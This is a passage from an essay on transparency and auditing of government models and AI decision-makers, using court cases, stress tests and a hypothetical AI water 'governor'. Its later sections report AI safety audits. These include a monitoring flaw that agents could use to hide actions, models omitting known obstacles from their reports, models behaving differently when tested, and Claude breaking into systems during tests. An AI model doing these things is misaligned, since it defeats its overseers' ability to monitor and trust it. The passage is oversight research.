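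In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, warned that decisions made with the AERIUS software could still be a "black box" to objectors, even though the software was on a public website with 190 fact sheets about its methods and data. Ministers had built the programme on policy choices, studies and assumptions that outsiders could not fully see.

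The court reasoned that objectors who can't see why the state thinks a permit is harmless can't dispute it with reasons. This puts them at an unfair disadvantage from the start of the case and prevents the judge from testing the decision properly. The court therefore required ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. People had to be able to assess this material or have someone assess it for them.

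The first defect it found shows why running the calculator was not enough. The programme relied on a forecast that average nitrogen deposition would fall by 385 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2030, with 315 of those moles coming from existing policy and cleaner technology, without new measures. Yet the concentration of ammonia in the air, a major source of this nitrogen, had not fallen since 2000, even though calculated emissions had. The provincial authority said it had allowed for this, but no document showed how. An objector could not have discovered this by running AERIUS, because the forecast was already built into it.

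*Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), a Dutch legal commentary, lists nine more defects. For example, the government had exempted very small sources of nitrogen based on calculations it didn't provide, and nobody could tell how it had estimated the share of farms that would close.

The court had already ruled on similar gaps in noise models. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister argued that objectors could have made an appointment to view the model's data. The court held that the minister should have attached the data to the noise report, published them digitally or, if neither was possible, stated in the report where people could see them. Benhadi also describes a 2014 case in which someone had entered a correction that the rules didn't allow and the software had ignored it, so anyone who saw only the inputs would have thought the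 result was wrong.

Making a model more open does not guarantee that the policy built on it is lawful. The court gave ministers a chance to repair the defects in AERIUS, but in 2019 it stopped authorities from using the nitrogen programme to grant permits, because the programme relied on future improvements to nature that were not certain enough under European law.

Farmers were the next to demand access. In October 2019, RIVM, the public health institute behind the calculations, described AERIUS as open source and said that outsiders could also access OPS, the model underneath it (RIVM, 2019). Stikstofclaim, a farmers' foundation, disagreed. Melkvee's *Stikstofclaim.nl eist openbaarheid belangrijkste stikstofmodel* reports its complaint that AERIUS sent users' data to a closed environment, where OPS did the calculation with code that outsiders could not check. RIVM released the code that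 November. The minister told parliament that the method and data had been public all along and that RIVM had added the code at the request of several parties (Tweede Kamer, 2019).

Two farmers' foundations also went to court for the emissions data. Some of it was confidential, because figures for a single chimney can reveal a company's business and figures for a single farm are personal data. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Lodders, Harbers and Schouten, 2020), a record of questions from members of parliament and the minister's answers, explains the compromise. RIVM asked for permission to publish in the ten confidential cases, and in the three where it was refused, it released totals for each site instead. It published the data in January 2020, more than two and a half years after the AERIUS ruling. The state still uses AERIUS to support permit decisions, and *Actualisatie AERIUS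 Calculator 2025* (Jonkers, de Jongh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent update.

### A Treasury model for hire

Four decades earlier, the British parliament had gone further than the Dutch court by letting outsiders change a model's assumptions. The Industry Act 1975 required the Treasury to keep a model of the economy on a computer and to let members of the public use it during office hours for a reasonable fee. They could enter their own assumptions about government policy or events abroad and get forecasts of output, unemployment, prices and earnings.

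The Act also required the Treasury to publish forecasts at least twice a year, with margins of error where possible. From time to time, the Treasury had to analyse the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been correct. This separates errors caused by wrong assumptions from errors caused by the model. Suppose the aquifer is at 17, and the town's governor forecasts a rise to 19 because it assumes a wet year. The year is dry, and the level falls to 10. Rerunning the model with a dry year gives 11, so 8 of the 9 units of error came from the weather assumption and 1 came from the model. Residents who saw only the forecast and the result would probably blame the governor for all 9.

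In practice, using the Treasury's model took money and training in economics. The best-known user is the ITEM Club, a forecasting group founded in 1977 and named after the "independent Treasury economic model". Its forecasts gave the public a second opinion from the government's own equations, so any disagreement had to come from assumptions or judgement. But comparing the two forecasts can't reveal an error in the equations they share.

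### Code that came out after the decision

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if nobody acted to slow the epidemic. The UK went into lockdown a week later. The team had published its results and a description of its method, but not its code, which Ferguson described as thousands of undocumented lines written more than 13 years earlier.

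The team released a cleaned-up version in late April, with help from software engineers at Microsoft and elsewhere. Critics soon complained that it could give different results when run twice with the same settings. Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, then ran the released code and got numbers mostly within 5% of those in the March report. This confirmed that the model produced the published figures but did not show whether it was right about the epidemic.

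Other researchers used the code to study the model itself. Edeling and colleagues (2021) found that its results depended mainly on 19 of its 940 parameters, and that uncertainty in the outputs could be up to three times the uncertainty in these inputs. Rice and colleagues (2020) simulated new combinations of policies. In the model, adding school closures to certain other measures led to more deaths in the long run, because it postponed infections to a later wave.

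These findings would have been more valuable in early March. The Dutch court's demand for publication "in good time" matters most in an emergency, when officials are busiest. A government can meet it only by preparing its code for publication before the emergency starts.

### A score that stayed secret

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the company behind the COMPAS risk score keep its method secret. Eric Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check his score's accuracy without knowing the method. The court replied that the score drew on public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, both of which he could verify.

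So Loomis could check the inputs but not the weights. If the tool gave heavy weight to a first arrest at a young age, he could confirm his age at the time but couldn't argue that the weight was too high. This is close to the inequality that the Dutch court refused to accept a year later. The Wisconsin court's remedy was to require that reports containing a score warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders. The warning might make a judge more cautious, but it gave Loomis no information he could use to challenge his score.

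A private company owned COMPAS, whereas Dutch ministers controlled AERIUS. A town that buys an AI governor from a vendor can avoid Wisconsin's problem by writing disclosure into the contract while it can still choose another vendor.

### Do people game a rule once they know it?

The US Federal Reserve had a more serious reason to keep its models secret. Since 2011 it has run annual stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and it uses the results to help set how much capital they must hold. A bank that knew the models in detail could arrange its business to do well on the test without becoming safer.

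Suppose a bank has $10 billion in each of two kinds of loan, and a recession would wipe out 6% of both. The model wrongly predicts 4% for the first kind and 8% for the second. While the model is secret, these errors cancel out, and it predicts the right total loss, $1.2 billion. Once the bank learns the percentages, it moves all its money into the first kind. The real loss would still be $1.2 billion, but the model now predicts $0.8 billion, which is a third too low.

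Business groups sued in December 2024 over the secrecy of the Federal Reserve's bank stress test, and their lawsuit led to a proposal to end that secrecy, according to Mondaq. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing the test's hypothetical recessions, and the recession it planned to use in 2026. The model documents give equations, variables and coefficients, as well as assumptions, limitations and alternatives, according to the Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor who supported the plan, said the test had been "obscure since inception" and had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring (American Banker).

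Michael Barr cast the only vote against. In his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that gaming and less conservative modelling would make the projections too optimistic and turn the test into "an ossified exercise". In February 2026, the Board froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first take account of public comments. Barr argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that the freeze was the stagnation he had warned about, since it left the buffers at outdated levels.

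Disclosure also helps a regulator find its mistakes. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that feedback would give it a chance to "correct any deficiencies" in the models (Federal Reserve (2026)). But which mistakes it finds depends on who sends the feedback. In the example, the bank has good reason to report that 8% is too high but none to report that 4% is too low. If the Fed corrects only the error it hears about, the model predicts $1 billion for the original loans, which is too low even though the bank hasn't moved any money. The test would get weaker even if every comment the Fed received were honest and correct.

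The public would bear much of the cost of a banking crisis, but few people read model documentation. The Fed received only five comments on its 2026 scenarios, though its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes a range of views among them. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, responded to the proposal and its model documents jointly with the Chamber of Commerce and other groups. Two new provisions in the final framework came from comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*).

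Banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 stress test than in any test since a 2020 reform (Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). It dropped by 1.6 percentage points, and all 32 banks stayed above their minimums. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributed the small decline to higher interest income, which came partly from a smaller fall in interest rates in its hypothetical recession, so the results don't prove that banks gamed the test. Banks also had little to gain from gaming it that year. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports a Federal Reserve governor's concern that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, and notes that the freeze limited this in 2026.

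The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr dissented again, saying the test would lack credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

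Nobody will know whether Barr is right about gaming until results start to count again, in 2027 at the earliest. A shift by banks towards the kinds of loan whose losses the published models underestimate would be strong evidence of gaming. A rise in pass rates would be weaker evidence, since pass rates would also rise if banks had become safer.

Leitner and Williams (2023) show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that keeping a stress-test model secret can deter banks from investments that would benefit society, because the banks can't tell whether those investments would make them fail the test. Similarly, a farmer who doesn't know when the town's governor will ration water may not plant at all.

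How much disclosure weakens a rule depends on what people can do with the information. If the governor publishes that it rations when the aquifer is at 14 or below, residents can avoid rationing only by leaving more water in the ground, which is what the town wants. If it publishes the meter patterns that trigger an inspection for illegal pools, owners can avoid one by filling their pools slowly. The town could instead publish that it inspects 5% of houses each year, chosen at random. Residents couldn't game that rule even if they knew everything about it except next year's draw.

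A similar division could work for the Fed. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who works at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using its stress test to set capital requirements and instead treat it as a flexible way to find weaknesses, 鲍 reports in the Chinese news article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banks would then know the rule they must follow but not what examiners would look for next.

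### Access without the means to use it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and releasing too many documents can hide important information. Disclosure can also put the burden on individuals to find problems and seek a remedy, and it achieves little if nobody with power has to respond.

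The 190 fact sheets that came with AERIUS did not explain how the forecast handled ammonia. Most people whose lives depend on an epidemic model cannot make use of its code. Journalists found racial disparities in COMPAS without ever seeing its code, and judges continued to use the tool.

One reply is that most citizens don't need to use what a government publishes, as long as somebody does. The Dutch court accepted this when it allowed for people to have others assess the material. Suppose each household in a town of 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of including someone able and willing to check the governor's model. The chance that at least one household includes such a person is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

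Disclosure to the whole town works much less well for a minority. If an error harms only 40 households in the east, and only people it harms would look for it, the chance that anyone checks is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Disclosure is therefore likely to miss mistakes that hurt only a few people, even though it is likely to uncover those that hurt everyone. The bankers in the Fed case already had experts, but a small group of residents may not, so the town could correct for this by paying for an expert whom any group can call on.

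The Dutch objectors also had a court that could quash the permits, something Ananny and Crawford rightly consider essential. If residents find an error in the governor's refill rule and nobody has to answer them, they learn only that they are badly governed. The reply fails completely if the governor's reasoning is incomprehensible in Rost's sense, because the expert couldn't follow it either.

### When publishing decisions makes them worse

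Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, raises a different objection, which applies even when citizens understand everything they read. He considers an expert who wants to seem competent and whose employer can observe her actions, their results, or both. Observing the results helps the employer, but observing the actions can do harm, because the expert may ignore what she privately knows and act as people expect a competent expert to act.

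The residents created this problem by dismissing any governor that rationed before a drought, and disclosure can extend it to decisions that nobody could see before. Suppose the governor decides each spring whether to fill a reserve tank, which is worthwhile only before a dry year. If nobody can see the tank, the governor gains nothing by misusing it, so it follows its forecast.

The town then starts publishing the tank's records at once, and residents vote on the governor before the summer. A full tank now counts against the governor, just as rationing did. A good governor that wants to stay in office leaves the tank empty every year, so in 30 of every 100 years the town enters a drought without a reserve.

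Publishing each record in the autumn, with the measured rainfall, solves the problem because residents can then judge the decision by whether the forecast was right. Residents get the same records either way, but the timing differs by a few months.

Delayed disclosure doesn't suit every decision. A household that loses its water in May needs the reasons then, because an explanation in October comes too late for an appeal. The town should delay releasing a record only if nobody needs it to challenge an order.

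Disclosure can also have effects besides the conformity Prat describes. In 1993 the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay of several years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the discussions before and after that decision. It reports signs that members conformed more but also prepared better, and the second effect seemed larger. Fear of conformity is therefore a reason to consider when to disclose, but only a weak reason for permanent secrecy.

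### What the law requires in December 2026

If the town were in the European Union, a household that lost its water could already demand an explanation under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

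Having a human sign off on a decision doesn't necessarily avoid this duty. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score. An AI governor's proposals might likewise count as automated decisions if a council approved whatever it was sent.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation in Article 86. People can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the main elements of a decision that seriously affected them and the system's role in it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act but relies on that definition, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim under it before then.

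The town's residents might not benefit even in 2027. Article 86 excludes AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, which the Act says includes the water supply. A governor that rations water to keep the wells from failing could plausibly fall under this exception. Its residents would then have to rely on data protection law, which covers decisions about individuals but not the rule for the whole town.

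Public registers address the more basic problem that people may not know an algorithm exists. The Netherlands has had a national register of government algorithms since 2022. Government policy, rather than an act of parliament, requires British central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. Since 2016, France has required public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to an individual decision and to explain its main rules on request. A register entry typically describes a system's purpose and the data it uses. Such an entry would tell the town's residents that they have an AI governor and roughly what it does, but it wouldn't let them check any of its orders.

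### What the town should publish

Montenegro (2026), in *Programmable Participatory Governance*, proposes a simple default, under which everything the government does is public and citizens' data are private. For the five gaps between the governor and the town's residents, it might work like this:

| Gap | What to publish | When and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| State | Dated aquifer levels from every gauge, with a log of faults and missing readings | To everyone, automatically |
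| Rules | The refill and rationing rules, the forecasts of demand, the evidence for each assumption and the margin of error | To everyone, before an order relies on them |
| Objective | How much weight the governor gives to failed wells, lost water and pumping costs, and who approved those weights | To everyone, before a vote on any change |
| Reasons | The facts behind each order, the alternatives the governor rejected and what would have changed the result | To the households affected, in time to appeal, with a summary for everyone |
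| Data held on residents | What the governor collects, what it infers and how long it keeps it | The general policy to everyone, and each household's record only to that household |

Disclosure by default is a problem when an official act reveals something private. If the governor keeps the water on at one house during a street shutoff because a dialysis patient lives there, publishing the full reason would disclose a neighbour's illness. The town could publish the number of medical exemptions in each district and give the details only to the household. But totals protect people only in large enough groups. If the town published total water use for a district with two houses, either family could subtract its own use and learn the other's, so the town should merge small districts before publishing any totals.

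Publication is least useful for the objective, because the governor can publish weights it doesn't follow. Residents also need to see what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, such as if the aquifer were at 40.

For that, the town should also publish a working copy of the simulation, including the governor's decision program, and let residents change the assumptions, as the Treasury once had to let the public do. The copy should be the version that makes the actual decisions and include the settings used for each past order, so that nobody has to reconstruct them as Eglen did. A computer in the public library would help people who can't install the simulation, and a hydrologist could be there once a week to answer questions. In a simulated society, the governor could publish each year's random draws after the year ends, so that inhabitants could replay that year under different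 orders.

Running alternatives can reveal choices that nobody mentioned. So far the town at level 14 has had two options, using 8 units of water or rationing to 5. A resident with the simulation might try 6. After a dry year the level would be 14 + 2 − 6 = 10, and the wells fail only below 10, so they would keep working. She could then try a second dry year with rationing to 5 units. The level would fall to 7 if the town had used 6 units in the first year, and to 8 if it had used 5. The wells would fail either way, so over two dry years, using 5 units in the first year instead of 6 prevents no failures.

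The governor might reasonably reply that its model can be wrong by a unit, as it was when it predicted 11 and the level fell to 10, and that a town planning to finish at exactly 10 has no margin for error. The two sides would then be arguing about how much water to give up for a margin of safety, which is for residents to decide. They could reach that question only because someone was able to try a number the governor hadn't offered.

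Residents still couldn't tell, by running the program in the library themselves, whether it is the same one that controls the valves. Somebody has to go into the pump house and compare the two.

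## Auditing: inspection on the citizens' behalf

The hydrologist is the obvious person to inspect the pump house, but most residents will have to take her word for what she finds. An audit lets them trust an inspector instead of the governor, which helps only if they find the inspector easier to judge.

Suppose residents think there is a 20% chance that their governor rations to save on pumping. The hydrologist would notice this 90% of the time, and she never accuses a careful governor by mistake. If she reports no fault, the chance falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If residents also think there is a 30% chance that she would hide a fault, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%. If the inspector is certainly honest but notices the problem only half the time, a clean report lowers it to 11%. A report of a fault would convince residents in all of these cases, so doubts about an inspector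 mainly make her clean reports less reassuring.

An auditor's report of a fault matters only if she can publish it and somebody has to respond. The town's charter could suspend an order automatically whenever she reports a fault. That would suit an order to cut off one household, but if she were mistaken about a rationing order, suspending it at a level of 14 would leave a 0.3 chance that the wells fail. For rationing orders, the charter could instead require the council to vote within a week of her report.

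### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can only put cases to a system and see its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests can find failures but can't rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs. Suppose the governor has a hidden rule that cuts off one household in one month. With 1,000 households and 12 months, there are 12,000 combinations, so 100 random tests have less than a 1% chance of finding the rule. A vendor that knows the tests in advance can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

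*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, so the hydrologist could reuse hers if the town replaced its governor.

An auditor can learn different things from logs and from documents. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, source code, internal test results and details of how people use the system. If the hydrologist learned that the governor's demand forecast was based only on data from houses with gardens, she would know to test it on flats. She couldn't find out how long the town keeps its meter readings even from a complete copy of the governor.

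White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internal numbers and retrain it to see what hidden abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Sample conversations can only suggest that it doesn't, but the evidence is stronger if no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal. The hydrologist could check the same way whether the governor registers which households have complained about it. Even if it does, she would still have to change a household's complaint record and run the case again to learn whether complaints affect its rulings.

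| Gap | Putting cases to the governor | Reading logs and documents | Inspecting the program and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Only what the governor reports | What the gauges recorded | The true state of a simulated world, but only an estimate for a real aquifer |
| Rules | Guesses based on its answers | The rules as its developers wrote them | The rules the program actually applies |
| Objective | Its rulings in invented cases | The goal its developers trained it for | Signs of other goals |
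| Reasons | Which changes to a case alter the ruling | The facts and explanations on record | Which internal signals affect the ruling |
| Data held on residents | Very little | What the town collects and how long it keeps it | What the governor infers from it |

None of this tells the hydrologist whether the gauge is right. For that she has to measure the water in a well herself.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the company's servers without copying the model, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. OpenAI tried on-site work in the summer of 2026 with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety. Each sent one researcher, who worked on devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.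 The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

### Replaying eight years of orders

Suppose the town has published its governor's objective, which is to ration only when a dry year would otherwise make the wells fail. Without rationing, a dry year lowers the aquifer by 6 units, and the wells fail below 10, so the governor should ration at any level below 16. The hydrologist gets the log for the last eight years and a copy of the program.

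| Year | Level | Order | Weather that followed | What the stated objective requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | Ration | Wet | Ration |
| 2 | 19 | None | Dry | None |
| 3 | 13 | Ration | Wet | Ration |
| 4 | 18 | Ration | Dry | None |
| 5 | 15 | Ration | Wet | Ration |
| 6 | 20 | None | Wet | None |
| 7 | 22 | None | Dry | None |
| 8 | 16 | Ration | Wet | None |

She starts by checking that the log is consistent. Each level should equal the previous one plus the refill minus the use, and she can get the rainfall from a weather station that the governor doesn't control. Suppose the governor had entered 15 for year 4 to excuse its order. That would contradict the year 3 entry, from which she would calculate 18 for year 4, and the year 5 entry, because a dry year with rationing would have lowered the level from 15 to 12. A false entry of 15 in year 8 would be harder to catch, because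 it is wrong by only one unit and the town's model has been wrong by that much before.

Next she gives the program each year's recorded inputs and compares its rulings with the orders the town received. If the program leaves the taps open in year 4, a different program or a person issued that year's order, or the log is incomplete. A governor built on a language model may give different answers to the same question, because such models often choose their words partly at random. The log has to include the random draws and the software version, or a mismatch will prove little.

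Even if the program reproduces all eight orders, the rationing in years 4 and 8 doesn't fit the stated objective. Residents who counted well failures would have noticed nothing wrong, because no wells failed.

The governor's orders have a more innocent explanation than saving on pumping. A patient governor might be guarding against two dry years in a row, which would take the aquifer from 18 to 9 even with rationing in the second year. Such a governor should ration at any level below 19, and every order in the table fits that rule.

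To test the other explanation, the hydrologist can rerun the program on the five years with rationing, changing only the price of electricity. If the governor still rations in every rerun, however low the price, then the price didn't cause those orders. She would then report that the governor had been more cautious than the town had announced. She could find the mismatch from the log alone, but she needs the program to find the likely cause.

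### Proving which program decided

A vendor may refuse to let anyone copy its program, and the hydrologist can't watch the pump house all year. Cryptography can help with both problems.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. For example, the governor could publish a short code calculated from each day's water-level reading. When it later reveals the reading, anyone can recalculate the code and check whether it matches. But only a few dozen levels are plausible, so a resident could discover the hidden reading by calculating the code for each one. To prevent this, the governor appends a long random number to the reading before calculating the code, and later reveals both together.

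A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that a program with a certain fingerprint produced a certain order from certain inputs. The hydrologist could inspect the program once and publish its fingerprint. Each household could then check for itself that the program she approved produced the order to cut off its water.

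Until recently, it was impractical to prove a large model's computation cryptographically. A 2025 preprint cited in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token, or piece of a word, for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core. At that speed, 1,000 tokens would take nearly 42 hours. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method whose proofs stay the same size however long the computation is, and applies it to a DeepSeek model.

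Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 graphics chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens with this model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

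FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That is practical for a town, which could prove a 1,000-token ruling for each of 1,000 households in about two and a half hours. A company that answers millions of questions a day could prove a random 1% of its replies, which would add about 72% to its chip time. If a cheaper model had secretly written one reply in 100, a check of 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies. The company would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

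The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which a month of hourly readings from one household's meter would nearly fill. It covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with what the whole-number version would have written, none matched word for word. The town would therefore have to use the whole-number version as its governor.

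A proof covers only the calculation. If the gauge sticks at 14 while the aquifer is at 17, the governor can produce a valid proof for a needless order. The proof also doesn't show that the approved program is a good one, or that the valves followed the order. If the town publishes a working copy of its governor, anyone can check an order by rerunning the calculation, so proofs are most useful when a vendor insists on secrecy.

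### What METR saw and the public did not

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The public version left some material out, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

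Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

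So the public learned something important about the monitoring without seeing the examples. The reason for the low estimate also matters, since the town has to repeat the audit whenever the vendor upgrades the governor if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they lacked even the black-box access that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes as the minimum. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. A critical review is still credible if the company could have blocked it, but readers can't tell whether the company blocked others.

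METR has worked under several different sets of terms, and they affect what readers can infer:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the cuts were misleading.
- In May 2026, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of another review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed.
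- In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had. It told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.
- For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data and could redact it, but METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on what was missing.

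In the November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore knew they couldn't check the argument, which is better than not knowing anything was missing. A town should give its auditor at least the right to say that her report has been censored, and should let a judge see what the vendor removed.

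### Auditors chosen by the audited

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company is to have four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers.

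Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. The accord creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

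Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. If the town copied this arrangement, the vendor would pick the hydrologist and its directors would read her findings.

There is good evidence that this sort of arrangement can corrupt an audit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A town could likewise assign its auditor at random from a list of qualified people and pay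 her from a charge on everyone's water bill.

Social ties, as well as money, can threaten an auditor's independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared this to bank supervision. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties haven't stopped METR from publishing criticisms, but they could still make it too quick to accept that a risk is low, and a reader outside the company can't easily check that judgement.

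The objection about staff may be easier to meet for an aquifer, where one hydrologist might be enough, than for an AI company, where auditors have much more to inspect. Anthropic's arrangement involved six embedded researchers, and Jacob Krell, a security specialist, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

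### The governor's own account, and AI that audits AI

An auditor can ask the governor to explain a decision, but a language model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons. Casper and colleagues warn that people can also manipulate common methods of explaining black-box systems so that harmful decisions look acceptable.

Omissions from an explanation may be even harder to notice. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work, according to its safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A governor might truthfully explain that it cut off the east because the pipes there leak, but not mention that the west's gauge had been broken since March. Checking whether each sentence was true wouldn't reveal the omission, so the hydrologist would have to compare the explanation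 with all the information the governor had.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and they don't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Replaying real orders avoids part of this problem, because the governor issued them before anyone chose them for an audit.

Auditors increasingly need AI to read all the records that AI systems produce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The agents found three cases but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff discovered the missing transcripts while collecting material for an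 outside audit by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. It was therefore still relying on Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. Its August risk report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

An auditor can measure how much an AI checker misses, rather than rely on a second AI that would itself need checking. She could hide 100 needless orders in a copy of the log and count how many the checker finds, although planted orders may be easier to spot than real ones. She could also run two different checkers on the real log. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second checker found half of the first one's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.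 If both are versions of the same model, they probably overlook the same faults, and could have missed many more than five.

### Rival auditors and citizens chosen by lot

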